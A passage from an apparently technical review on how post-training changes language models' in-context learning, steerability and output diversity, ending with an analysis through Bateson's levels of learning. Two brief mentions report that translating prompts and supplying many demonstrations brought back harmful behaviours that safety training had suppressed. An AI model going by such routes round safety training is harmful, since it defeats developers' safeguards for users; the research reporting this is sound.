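where π is the base model's probability, r is the reward and β is larger when training does less to keep the model close to its base. If every answer expressing one view earns at least Δ more reward than every answer expressing the other, training multiplies the odds in its favour by at least exp(βΔ). With βΔ equal to 5, that factor is about 148. If each demonstration favours the other view by 9 to 1, the model needs between two and three extra demonstrations to cancel it out. But the formula applies separately to each prompt, and a good reward would favour the other view whenever the user asks for it. Whether training on neutral prompts also affects prompts that request a view is a question for experiments.

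In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions in which each of the two options expresses one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained models always to favour one side, then instructed them to answer according to the other. The models could follow either side at first but became harder to steer as training went on. This happened with supervised training on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, with direct preference optimisation on GPT-4.1 mini, and with reinforcement learning from preferences on Llama 3.1. A larger β made the effect worse.

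The effect carried over to topics absent from training and to written answers. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still write arguments for it, though this ability also declined with further training. When asked which option expressed the opposing view, the models could no longer identify it, so their failures were mostly not refusals to follow the instruction.

These results show that any of the three methods can reduce steerability, but not how much each contributes in released models, because developers combine many aims and would not deliberately train on one side of every dispute. Dierking and colleagues also steered the models with explicit instructions instead of demonstrations.

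Some developers publish the model after each stage, which makes it possible to locate changes in real pipelines. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights. They had each version answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

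| Olmo 3 version | Supervised training | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from the reasoning of only two other models and lost most of its variety at once. The Instruct version's supervised data came from more sources, and preference tuning then removed more variety. The choice of data seems to matter as much as the method. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's supervised training started from the Think version's supervised checkpoint, not from the base model.

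Other results also vary between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that supervised training reduced the range of OLMo 2 7B's stories by 42.3% and preference tuning reduced it by 20.5%, while for the 13B model the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that supervised training caused most of the convergence among models on the same popular answers. When asked to pick a word, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After supervised training it was the top answer, at 14%, though part of this change comes from the model learning to answer the question. Later training stages reduced the share to 7% and then 2%.

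A model whose responses vary less can still be steerable, however. It may recommend the same recipe every time but switch immediately when a user mentions being vegan. Models can even get better at using new information during the training stage that reduces variety most. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models lists of arbitrary pairings, then some distracting text, and asked for one of the pairs. Supervised training reduced OLMo 2 7B's errors from 194 to 58 in 400 trials, and the later stages changed little. In a separate Olmo 3 model trained on code by reinforcement learning alone, recall got worse.

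To recall a pairing, the model does not have to make an uncertain judgement about a person or overcome a strong expectation. Supervised training could therefore improve recall while making the model worse at predicting survey answers. Steerability tests with demonstrations still need to be run on each published stage. Without them, the evidence on real pipelines does not justify blaming preference tuning in particular.

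### Predicting where people disagree

Post-training does not harm every prediction about people. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict what share of a described group would choose each answer to a question. A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option the same probability scores 0.

Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered the score on the most divisive questions. Hu and colleagues estimated that tuning added 6.5 points directly, probably through better instruction following, and took away 1.7 by making predictions less spread out. Among models with over 10 billion weights, the tuned versions generally scored higher overall, with OLMo 2 32B rising from 15.9 to 19.8.

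Hu and colleagues read the probability that base models gave each option, but asked tuned models to write down percentages because these models did much better that way. A tuned model may therefore retain information about disagreement that its token probabilities don't reflect. Sorensen and colleagues' loss measure uses token probabilities, so it may overstate what the models have lost.

### Demonstrations that lower scores

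Some reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, do worse with demonstrations than without them. DeepSeek evaluates its reasoning models without demonstrations for this reason, and OpenAI advises against prompting its reasoning models with worked chains of thought.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, suspected that the usual examples were too poor for these models. As examples, they gave five reasoning models problems similar to the one in the test, with detailed solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Accuracy still fell in every case. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Three examples lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by 4% to 8%.

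The models often treated a test problem that resembled the example as if it were the same problem. In one case, the example's solution split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums near 18. The test problem used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22, and the model copied the split even though it did not apply. In other cases, the example contained a useful method, but the model failed to apply it to the new problem. In one remedy, the model first described how the two problems differed, then extracted the useful ideas from the example, and then solved the new problem without seeing the example. This raised one 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score 12 points above its score without examples.

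This failure to use a prompt well may not come from post-training. Wang, Liang and colleagues did not test the corresponding base models, which might have copied just as much. The examples were also very long. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), accuracy rose back to about 68% when the prompt had few enough demonstrations to be as short as an ordinary few-shot prompt. Adding more high-quality material eventually made performance worse than with no such material.

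The harm is not general either. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) covers 12 models and two classification tasks, and ten models gave usable results on each task. Demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 23.9 points on news and 3.4 points on legal text. They hurt one model on news and two on legal text, and only Llama 3.3 70B did worse on both.

### Beliefs stated in the prompt

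Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, studied how far models accept false statements from users. They wrote false versions of 3,462 facts and expressed each in 19 ways, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" or "My brother believes the capital of France is London". They then asked the model whether Paris was the capital and whether London was, and counted the false belief as accepted if the model answered no to the first question and yes to the second. Each model's results excluded facts it did not already know.

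They tested 18 models and analysed the 16 that knew enough of the facts. Instruction-tuned models generally accepted the false beliefs less often than their base versions did. The clear exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version accepted them 18.1% more. Among the Llama and Gemma models, larger ones also tended to accept fewer false beliefs. False beliefs phrased as commands to remember something or as appeals to authority were more persuasive than average, while those phrased as hedged statements or reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive.

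Du and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning has this effect because it rewards models for attending to instructions and demonstrations in the prompt. But that would more likely make them accept what the prompt says. A better explanation may be that tuned models treat the statement as a claim to check, while base models treat it as the start of a text that will probably stay consistent.

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, found that this resistance depends on how much text supports the claim. They gave models either a single false sentence, such as one saying that Lionel Messi plays basketball, or a short passage that added details about his basketball career. The table gives how often each model followed the false claim:

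| Model | One sentence, base → tuned | Passage, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much less likely to accept a false claim stated without detail, but hardly less likely to accept a detailed one, even though the added details were also false. The tuned models still used the prompt, but a claim had to be more detailed to influence them.

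### When a model should resist its prompt

Whether a model is wrong to resist what its context says depends on who is in a position to know the answer. A labeller decides what "negative" means in their own dataset, and a survey respondent is the best source on her own opinions, so a model that holds to its expectations in these cases is making a mistake. But a model is right to ignore a claim that London is the capital of France, because saying so doesn't make it true.

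In cases between these, either the model's memory or the prompt could be wrong. If a country has moved its capital since pretraining ended, a model that relies on its memory will give an outdated answer. But a web page that reports such a move may be a hoax, so the model should consider how reliable the source is. The Messi experiment suggests that small tuned models are too easily swayed by detail, which anyone can invent.

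Developers also want models to resist some clear requests. Arora and colleagues found that enough demonstrations could bring back behaviours that post-training had discouraged, so in that setting a model that is easier to steer is also less safe.

A model that gave all prompts less weight would do better at rejecting false claims and worse at predicting one person's answers. A more selective model could do well at both. The belief experiments can't distinguish between these two models because Du et al. and Pandere et al. tested only false statements, so a model that ignored every prompt would have got a perfect score.

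## Whether the lost flexibility is erased or suppressed

A tuned model that keeps giving the usual labels after a dozen flipped demonstrations may have lost the ability to apply the reversed rule. In that case fine-tuning has erased the ability, and only new training can supply it. The model may also still have the ability but rarely use it, which would mean that fine-tuning has suppressed it and a better prompt might bring it back. In the hidden-task formula, suppression lowers p(t | D), the probability of the task given the demonstrations. Erasure damages p(y | x, t), the model's knowledge of how to do the task, or sets the task's prior probability to exactly zero.

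Researchers can look for a surviving ability by rewording the prompt, adding demonstrations, retraining the model briefly or changing its internal activations. If any of these brings the ability back, at least part of it survived, unless the method itself supplied what was missing. Demonstrations and retraining can teach a model something new, so they need a control. Failure to bring the ability back is much weaker evidence that it was erased, because another method might have worked.

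### Moving the prompt away from the fine-tuning data

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, began with small transformers trained on linear regression, much like those of Raventós and colleagues. Some pretraining prompts used hidden lists of numbers from a fixed set, and others used new lists drawn from a bell curve. The best strategy for this mixture is to blend a prediction that assumes a list from the fixed set with one from ridge regression, weighting each by how likely its kind of list is, given the examples in the prompt. They then fine-tuned the networks on the fixed set alone, which made them better on those lists and worse on new ones, especially when the prompts resembled the fine-tuning data.

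The networks might have lost the ability to do ridge regression, or they might have kept it but too often treated lists as coming from the fixed set. Kotha and colleagues tested this by multiplying all the answers in a prompt by a constant, then dividing the network's prediction by the same constant. The ridge estimate is proportional to the answers, so if the answers are tripled, dividing the new prediction by three gives the original one. The same method still solves the task, but the tripled answers no longer look as if they came from the fixed set. Scaling recovered some of the lost performance, so at least part of the ability had survived. They concluded that fine-tuning skews how a model implicitly infers which task a prompt contains.

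*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* describes translating prompts into other languages to make them less like instruction data, which are mostly in English. In the test prompts, the demonstrations called for one answer, while the last input, read as an instruction, called for another. Instruction-tuned models followed the demonstrations less often than their base versions did, but translation narrowed the gap. Translation also led ChatGPT to give harmful answers that safety training had suppressed.

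If a model handles English and French partly with separate mechanisms, fine-tuning on English could have damaged the ability in English and left it intact in French. Recovering the ability through translation would then show that it survived somewhere in the model, but not that English prompts could still reach it.

In one older experiment, the model's wrong guess about the task was visible in its output. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) describes fine-tuning mT5 XXL, a multilingual model, on a single inference dataset. The model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions with one demonstration dropped sharply, and it began to answer them with "True" or "False". This happened at the very beginning of fine-tuning, which is early for a model to have lost its general knowledge.

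### Supplying the task inside the network

A more direct test keeps the prompt and changes the model's activations. Transformers move information between tokens through attention heads, components that let the calculation at one token draw on earlier tokens. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, used certain heads to build a "function vector", a list of numbers that represents a task. They did so in three steps:

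1. Give the model demonstrations with shuffled labels, which usually lead to a wrong answer.
2. Replace one head's output with its average output on correct demonstrations, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Take the ten heads with the largest effect and add up their average outputs on correct demonstrations.

They then fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of new tasks and tested them on four general tasks. Five-shot scores fell in all 12 combinations of model and training sequence in their main results, while zero-shot scores fell less or, in two cases, rose. The largest gap was in Llama 2 7B after a sequence of classification tasks, where the zero-shot average fell by 4.5 points and the five-shot average by 19.6. Further fine-tuning can therefore damage a model's use of demonstrations far more than zero-shot scores would show.

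In one set of runs, adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag, the test of passage endings, raised HellaSwag scores by an average of 7.3 points. In another, subtracting the vector of the most recently trained task raised a model's HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. The subtraction is stronger evidence because it adds nothing from the original model. Jiang and colleagues conclude that new tasks suppress old ones without erasing them. But they tried each change at five layers and reported the best result, which exaggerates the gains. The scores also did not fully recover.

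They also trained models with a penalty for changing the function vectors. On a slightly larger set of tests, Llama 2 7B's average five-shot score after the classification sequence was 53.2 with the penalty and 27.7 without it, compared with 54.4 before the sequence. The penalty prevented most of the damage, but this does not show whether the flexibility would otherwise have been erased or only suppressed.

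### Brief retraining

If a model relearns an ability much faster than a suitable control learns it, the model probably still had some of that ability. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports this for models fine-tuned to stop producing stories with a plot twist. They relearned the skill from fewer examples than a control model needed and ended with a lower loss. Symbol tuning and Spectrum Tuning also repair flexibility by retraining, but their published results don't include this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the repair was new learning.

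An experiment on mathematical reasoning shows that a failed recovery can be misleading. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained a nine-billion-parameter base model on 579 of its own worked solutions, about eight times each. Twenty further updates on everyday instructions cut its accuracy on new problems from 95.4% to 59.3%. A copy trained on 4,480 solutions once each stayed at about 95% after the same updates.

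Sheikh first tried to recover the ability without training. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model stopped too early recovered 41% of the extra loss, and preventing it from stopping recovered 43%. After a harsher round of training on bare answers, the first method recovered 6.5% and the second nothing. By a criterion fixed in advance, these results counted as lost ability. But five updates on fresh worked solutions closed 98% of the gap left by the instruction training, while barely changing the copy. Twenty updates on reasoning about everyday requests, with almost no mathematics in them, worked just as well. The model had kept its mathematics but lost the habit of reasoning to the end.

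The flexibility was more likely to survive in this case because Sheikh trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights untouched. Jiang and colleagues also used adapters by default. Fine-tuning that changes every weight can do more lasting harm.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that such harm can follow suppression if training goes on long enough. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in, for example, six ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The networks soon stopped producing the other three expansions. But when those expansions appeared earlier in a text, the networks could still interpret them and predict what came next. This ability began to fail only after orders of magnitude more training.

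The two losses depended differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update to the weights. If successive updates push a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they push it in random directions, they partly cancel, and it moves about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Suppression followed the first pattern and the later damage followed the second. The fine-tuning data had pushed the networks to stop using the old expansions, but nothing in the data pushed them to forget how to read those expansions, and they lost that knowledge gradually through accumulated noise in the updates.

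A model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone behaved similarly. It stopped writing French well before 100 updates, and its internal representation of French deteriorated after about 100. It relearned French at once before that point, but much less readily afterward. So the same fine-tuning run can suppress an ability early on and erase much of it later. In the grammar experiments, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the later damage. The step counts come from small models and narrow data, so they are weak evidence of where a commercial model ends up after post-training.

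### The same attention heads with different weight

Pandere and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models resist a short false statement but usually accept the same claim in a detailed passage. Rewording the claim in this way in effect recovers the lost flexibility, showing that tuned models can still take a fact from the prompt when it contradicts their memory. The researchers also looked for the components responsible, distinguishing "context heads", which push the answer towards what the prompt states, from "memory heads", which push it towards what the model learned in training. They wanted to know whether tuning recruits different heads or changes the influence of the same ones.

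Tuning mostly changes how much influence the same attention heads have. With short false statements, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same in a base model and its tuned version. Only two or three heads per model family switched between the two roles. The connections between heads overlapped less, especially in Qwen, so tuning may have somewhat changed how the heads are connected.

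To check that these heads matter, Pandere and colleagues suppressed the top five context heads. This made the base models follow the false statement less often, by 31 points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. Suppressing five random heads from the same part of the network changed almost nothing. Suppressing the top five memory heads in the tuned models made them follow the prompt more often, by 4 points in Llama, 15 in Qwen and 25 in Gemma. This restored about half of what tuning had taken away in Gemma and about a tenth in Llama. The small effect in Llama doesn't show that tuning erased the rest, because other heads may also favour memory.

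The evidence is narrow. The models had three or four billion weights, every answer was a single token, and most of the questions asked which sport an athlete plays. Adopting one stated fact is also simpler than inferring a labeller's rule from several demonstrations.

The effect of fine-tuning on in-context learning may depend on which attention weights it changes. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, while its value matrix determines what information it passes along. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, a theoretical analysis of a simplified form of attention, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) found that fine-tuning all the weights for zero-shot performance could harm in-context learning, while changing only the value matrix improved zero-shot performance and preserved in-context learning. Adding a few-shot term to the loss helped mainly on the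 task used in training and made in-context learning worse on other tasks, which is a reason for caution about repairing a model with demonstrations of only one task.

### Information that the answers do not use

A model's activations may contain information that its answers don't reflect. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probe predictions with the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In another, they judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

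The score, d′, is 0 for guessing. A score of 1 on the authorship task means that the model rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text 76% of the time, and a negative score means that it tends to rank them the wrong way round. Probes had median scores of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near zero, and many were negative. Post-training lowered the answers' scores by 0.34 on average but greatly improved several models' judgements of negated statements. The table shows two models before and after supervised fine-tuning:

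| Model | Authorship of textbook summaries | Truth of negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 → −0.50 | 0.80 → 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 → −0.04 | −0.88 → 4.54 |

Probes had already reached the maximum of 4.54 on the negated statements in both base models. A gap between what a model represents and what it answers can therefore exist before any post-training, and post-training can either create or remove such a gap.

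Demonstrations recovered only part of the loss on authorship. With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, most models improved, but the post-trained model was still behind its base version in all five comparisons. On chat messages, for example, the post-trained Gemma 3 4B scored −0.27 and its base version scored 0.48. Neither version consistently gained more from the examples. Post-training seems to have changed these models' starting performance more than how much they learned from the prompt.

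Laubrock then copied activations from one version of a model into the other. Halfway through the network, copying the activations for the question and answer cue that followed the text transferred the whole difference in how the two versions judged textbook summaries, while copying those for the text had no effect. The tuned Apertus model scored 0.41 with the base model's activations for the question and cue, almost the same as the base model's 0.43. The tuned model's upper layers could evidently still produce the better answer when they received the right input. In earlier layers of Apertus, however, the activations for the text did contribute, so tuning had changed more than the final step.

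A successful probe is weaker evidence than a successful copy. A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it can use a pattern that the model never uses. On authorship, classifiers given only word frequencies did about as well as the probes. This shows that the clues were easy to find in the texts, so the probes' success is little evidence that the models distinguished between writers.

A small amount of training could change which clues the model used in its answers. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled judgements of news articles. Its score rose to 2.18 on newspaper articles from another source and 1.39 on textbook summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 when the added labels were random. Its score on chat messages fell to −0.58, because features that mark AI writing in news tend to mark human writing in chats. Probes could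 still identify who wrote the chats about as well as before. A model can thus seem to have lost an ability when training has taught it a rule that is wrong for the texts being tested.

### Drifting back towards the base model

If post-training mostly suppresses what a base model can do, further training on something unrelated might undo part of that suppression. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned four post-trained models on news-style or biomedical documents to teach them new facts, then measured seven general abilities. The abilities that post-training had improved most tended to fall most, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.98 depending on the model.

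| Model and test | Base | Post-trained | After news documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 15.6 | 85.3 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, BIG-Bench Hard | 56.5 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU-Pro | 47.4 | 34.7 | 26.9 |

The third row is the most relevant to suppression. Post-training had lowered Qwen3's score on BIG-Bench Hard, and training on news articles brought most of it back. The articles could hardly have taught the model those tasks, so the ability had probably survived post-training. In the fourth row, by contrast, the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was already below the base model's and fell further.

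The correlations also overstate the pattern somewhat. Each one compares a model's gain from the base score to the post-trained score with its drop from the post-trained score to the final score. If a model happens to do unusually well on one test after post-training, both the gain and the drop increase, which produces some correlation even without any reversion. Padmanabhan and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning "systematically" returns a model to its pretrained behaviour is therefore too strong, although three of the four models fit it well.

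They did not measure in-context steerability. The obvious experiment is to take a tuned model that does badly on Sorensen and colleagues' survey questions, train it briefly on ordinary documents, and test it again. If its loss fell towards the base model's even though the added training included no surveys or demonstrations, post-training probably suppressed the flexibility. If the loss stayed high, the flexibility might be gone, or training on ordinary documents might be the wrong way to restore it.

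## Whether this fine-tuning is Bateson's Learning II

No published study seems to apply Bateson's levels to these training methods, so any answer rests on argument. If a model that reads demonstrations is doing Learning I, correcting its choices within a set of alternatives, then training that changes how it does so may be Learning II. But the model's weights stay the same while it reads, and if that makes its behaviour zero learning, there is no Learning I for the training to change.

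### The player who never learns

The ideal player in von Neumann's theory of games is Bateson's most extreme case of zero learning, and it can do much of what a language model does with a prompt. It makes exploratory moves when it calculates that the information justifies them. It can respond to an opponent's overall strategy as well as to single moves. In matching pennies it picks heads or tails at random, because any pattern would help its opponent. It can even discover that it was wrong, when the move most likely to succeed fails and another would have won. But it had already used the available information correctly, so the discovery doesn't improve its skill, and when the same problem returns it does the same calculation and makes the same move.

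An ideally Bayesian language model would be a player of this kind. In Xie and colleagues' account, the model starts with a fixed set of tasks and a probability for each, and it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every demonstration. A wrong prediction halfway through the prompt is not a mistake that the model could learn from, since unlikely labels sometimes turn up. So the closer in-context learning comes to Bayes' rule, the weaker the case that it is more than zero learning. Real models do misuse information, for instance by giving different answers when the demonstrations change order, but they misuse it in the same way every time they get the same prompt.

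Bateson saw that this reasoning can explain away any learning. Pavlov's dog ignores the buzzer at first, then salivates at it after several pairings with food. If those pairings count as part of the later situation, the dog has met two different situations, and its circuits might have been fixed from the start to respond differently to each. In that case, the dog has told the situations apart without learning anything. By this reasoning, every behaviour would count as innate. To avoid this, Bateson assumed that contexts can recur and that animals divide their experience into repeatable episodes.

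The story about fixed circuits is far-fetched for a dog but literally true of a language model, with pretraining in place of the dog's genes. The model applies the same calculation to a prompt with three demonstrations as to a prompt with none, and anyone with the weights could work out both results in advance.

But a few-shot prompt also contains recurring episodes. Each labeled review is another case of the same situation, and the model may label the tenth review differently than it would have if that review had come first. If the model treats the reviews as repeats, Bateson's assumption holds for it as well as for the dog. There is some sign that it does. The OPT models trained with three line breaks between demonstrations did worse with a different separator, so they had apparently learned to treat the line breaks as the boundary between episodes.

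The level therefore depends on what counts as one trial:

| One trial is | A fixed network reading a prompt shows | A change to the weights is |
|---|---|---|
| A whole prompt | Zero learning | Learning I |
| One item within a prompt | Learning I | Possibly Learning II |

Counting each item in a prompt as a trial is closer to the experiments Bateson used, where a session contained many trials. It is also more informative, because if a whole prompt is one trial, all fine-tuning is Learning I, whether it stores a single fact or changes how the model reads every later prompt.

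Learning from a few-shot prompt is an awkward fit for Learning I, because Bateson thought that all learning above the zero level involves trial and error, and the model makes no visible attempts. It does compute a probability for each label before that label appears, but nobody sees or scores these predictions. The case for Learning I is clearer when the model acts and then receives the result, as when it recommends flights to a simulated user or tries the same Minesweeper board three times.

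### A definition from computer science

Learning theorists have their own standard, "probably approximately correct" learning, and in-context learning meets its form according to de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*. A learner sees examples drawn from one distribution, P, and must then label inputs drawn from another, Q. It has learned the task if

Pr[error ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for any P and Q over the same inputs, where ε is the error that the standard tolerates and 1 − δ is the required confidence. The definition does not restrict how the learner stores what it has seen, so a model that merely has the examples in its prompt can qualify. Whether it does qualify depends on how it performs when Q differs from P.

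To test whether in-context learning is a form of learning, de Wynter gave four models, including GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B, up to 100 examples of nine tasks and collected 1.89 million predictions from each. The tasks included deciding whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros, whether a route through a maze is valid and whether one string is the reverse of another. The tasks used artificial symbols so that the models would rely on the prompt instead of on what they already knew. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, many more than most few-shot prompts contain. With the best kind of prompt for each task, the models averaged 94% at finding a fixed pattern in a string but only 61% at recognising reversed strings, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the examples, and it fell most when de Wynter prompted the models to reason step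 by step. de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

Learning I should make scores rise with the number of examples, but part of this rise came only from better-formatted replies. When the prompt for one maze task contained examples and no instruction, accuracy went from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. Since guessing would have given about 50%, most of the early errors must have been replies in an unusable form. GPT-4o also did at least as well on average when all its examples had the negative label. This is harder to explain as learning from the examples, since they can't show what separates positive cases from negative ones. It may have happened because most of the prompts also described the task in words.

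The brittleness is weaker evidence against learning than it looks. Decision trees and other traditional methods clearly learn from examples, yet they also got worse on shifted inputs in all but one of the tasks where de Wynter tested them. The definition of learning doesn't settle Bateson's question either. It concerns accuracy on new inputs, so von Neumann's player could meet it without ever correcting a mistake.

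### How far a fixed network can get

A related dispute concerns continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, including text by people who were learning as they wrote. It is unclear whether a model that only learned to imitate could then learn as those people did, with its weights frozen.

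Sceptics imagine one network imitating another that is learning to play an Atari game. The player improves through millions of changes to its weights, but the imitator, once trained, would have to reproduce all that improvement with its activations alone. It might copy a beginner or an expert very well and still be unable to copy the learning process that turns one into the other. Sceptics also imagine training a model on text that contains no linear algebra, then putting a linear algebra textbook in its prompt. They predict that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the book, because each concept depends on earlier ones and the model would have to make sense of them all in a single pass through a limited number of layers.

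The best reply is that a model can build on its own writing. Each token it produces becomes input, so it can work out one concept, write an explanation suited to how it reads, and use that explanation to reach the next concept. Sceptics answer that the same fixed weights must interpret these notes from scratch each time. Without the experiment, both positions are guesses.

Both sides accept that a frozen network can choose among concepts it already has, so their dispute does not undermine the claim that models do some Learning I, though it matters more for Learning II. If the sceptics are right, a prompt can never give a model a really new concept, and only training can enlarge its set of alternatives. Otherwise, a long enough prompt could enlarge it too.

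### Applying the two-way test

For a language model, Bateson's two-way test compares a trained model with the same model before the training in question. Each method could create a different expectation:

| Training | Expectation it could create | Task that fits | Task that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-training with ordinary labels | Demonstrations show which familiar kind of task this is | A new dataset with ordinary labels | A dataset with its labels rearranged |
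| Instruction tuning | Requests and labels mean what they usually mean | A new request in plain words | Flipped labels |
| Symbol tuning | Labels are arbitrary and only the pairs matter | New symbols | Labels whose meaning gives the answer away |
| Preference tuning | One kind of answer is best | A user who likes that kind | A user who likes another kind |

**Meta-training** probably passes the test. On the factual relations in LAMA, a single demonstration helped the tuned model far more than the untuned one, which is the predicted gain. MetaICL showed the predicted loss, keeping nearly all the benefit of its demonstrations even when every label was wrong. But the gain and the loss come from different models, and MetaICL's result comes from one prompt length, so it does not show how fast the model would have learned the new arrangement.

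The best single piece of evidence comes from instruction tuning, because the gain and the loss appeared in the same models. After tuning, the smallest Flan-PaLM model was better on average at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" from demonstrations, but it and the larger models were worse at following flipped labels. If tuning had simply damaged the ability to use demonstrations, both scores should have fallen. The gain was uneven, though, with a large loss on one dataset, so the result needs to be replicated on newer models with a full range of prompt lengths.

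T5 models tuned without few-shot prompts are a less clear case. After this tuning, demonstrations lowered their exam scores, and their better zero-shot answers may reflect a better starting guess rather than faster learning.

In a control for symbol tuning, training with randomly assigned symbols did not help, so the gain came from the rule in the training prompts rather than from practice with odd labels. The 8-billion-parameter model shows the two-way pattern clearly, since it learned new symbols better but did worse with natural labels.

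The larger models improved with both kinds of label, perhaps because they had learned when to trust a label's ordinary meaning. This would be a more impressive kind of Learning II than the small model's, but the two-way test would not detect it. The test detects an expectation through the mistakes it causes, and a learner that applies each expectation only where it is right doesn't make those mistakes.

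Preference tuning has the weakest case for being Learning II. Dierking and colleagues found that models became steadily harder to steer away from the side they had trained on, even on new topics. Nobody has shown a matching gain in learning the trained side. The models already favoured that side, so they had nothing left to learn about it. They also became unable to tell which option expressed the opposing view, which looks more like damage than a strong expectation.

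A fairer test would hide the favoured answer at the start. For example, a prompt could show a user's ratings of short and long answers as arbitrary symbols, so the model had to work out which symbol meant approval. If preference tuning had taught the model that people like short answers, it should need fewer ratings than its base version to understand a user who likes them, and more to understand one who doesn't.

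### Adding alternatives or shifting the odds

Bateson first defined Learning II as the revision of the set from which a learner chooses. Within a few pages, he broadened the definition to any change in the process of Learning I, such as a change in that set or a new way of dividing up experience.

On the strict reading, Learning II requires a change in the set of alternatives the model chooses from, and most effects of post-training don't qualify. Enough demonstrations brought back behaviours that developers had discouraged, and enough flipped labels led a tuned model to adopt the reversed rule, so these alternatives were already in the set. The best example of an added alternative is the small model that almost never applied newly defined word endings before it practised on artificial documents and almost always did afterwards, but that practice was extra pretraining rather than ordinary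 post-training.

Very long fine-tuning eventually destroyed knowledge in Luo and colleagues' experiments, but only through random noise in the weight updates. Bateson sorted learning by the errors it corrects, so accidentally removing alternatives from the set, without correcting an error, does not count as Learning II.

The strict reading also needs a sharp edge to the set, and a probability over tasks doesn't have one. A practical substitute would be to count a task as an alternative if the demonstrations in the prompt could make it the model's favourite. Suppose that the odds on the task start at o and that each demonstration multiplies them by r. The task is then an alternative in a k-shot prompt if

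o × rᵏ > 1

In the earlier example, where r is 9, cutting the prior of the reversed-label task to 0.001 removes the task from the set for a user who supplies three demonstrations, but not for one who supplies four. It would be strange if the same training were Learning II for one user and not for the other. The broad reading avoids this, because any change in the number of demonstrations a model needs is a change in how it learns.

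Even the broad reading excludes training that only makes a model more confident. Suppose training multiplies all the model's log odds by a constant c greater than 1. If the log odds after k demonstrations were a + bk, they become c(a + bk). Both expressions cross zero at k = −a/b, so the model's preferred answer switches after the same number of demonstrations as before. Bateson measured learning by the number of trials needed, which this training leaves unchanged. Such overconfidence could account for some of the large rise in loss that Sorensen and colleagues measured.

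### Whether an instruction is a context marker

On the broad reading, new context markers are enough for Learning II, so it matters whether instructions are markers. A marker can classify a situation, and it can also change the standing of whatever comes with it. One of Bateson's examples is the Pope's throne, which gives announcements made from it a special authority that the same words would not have over dinner.

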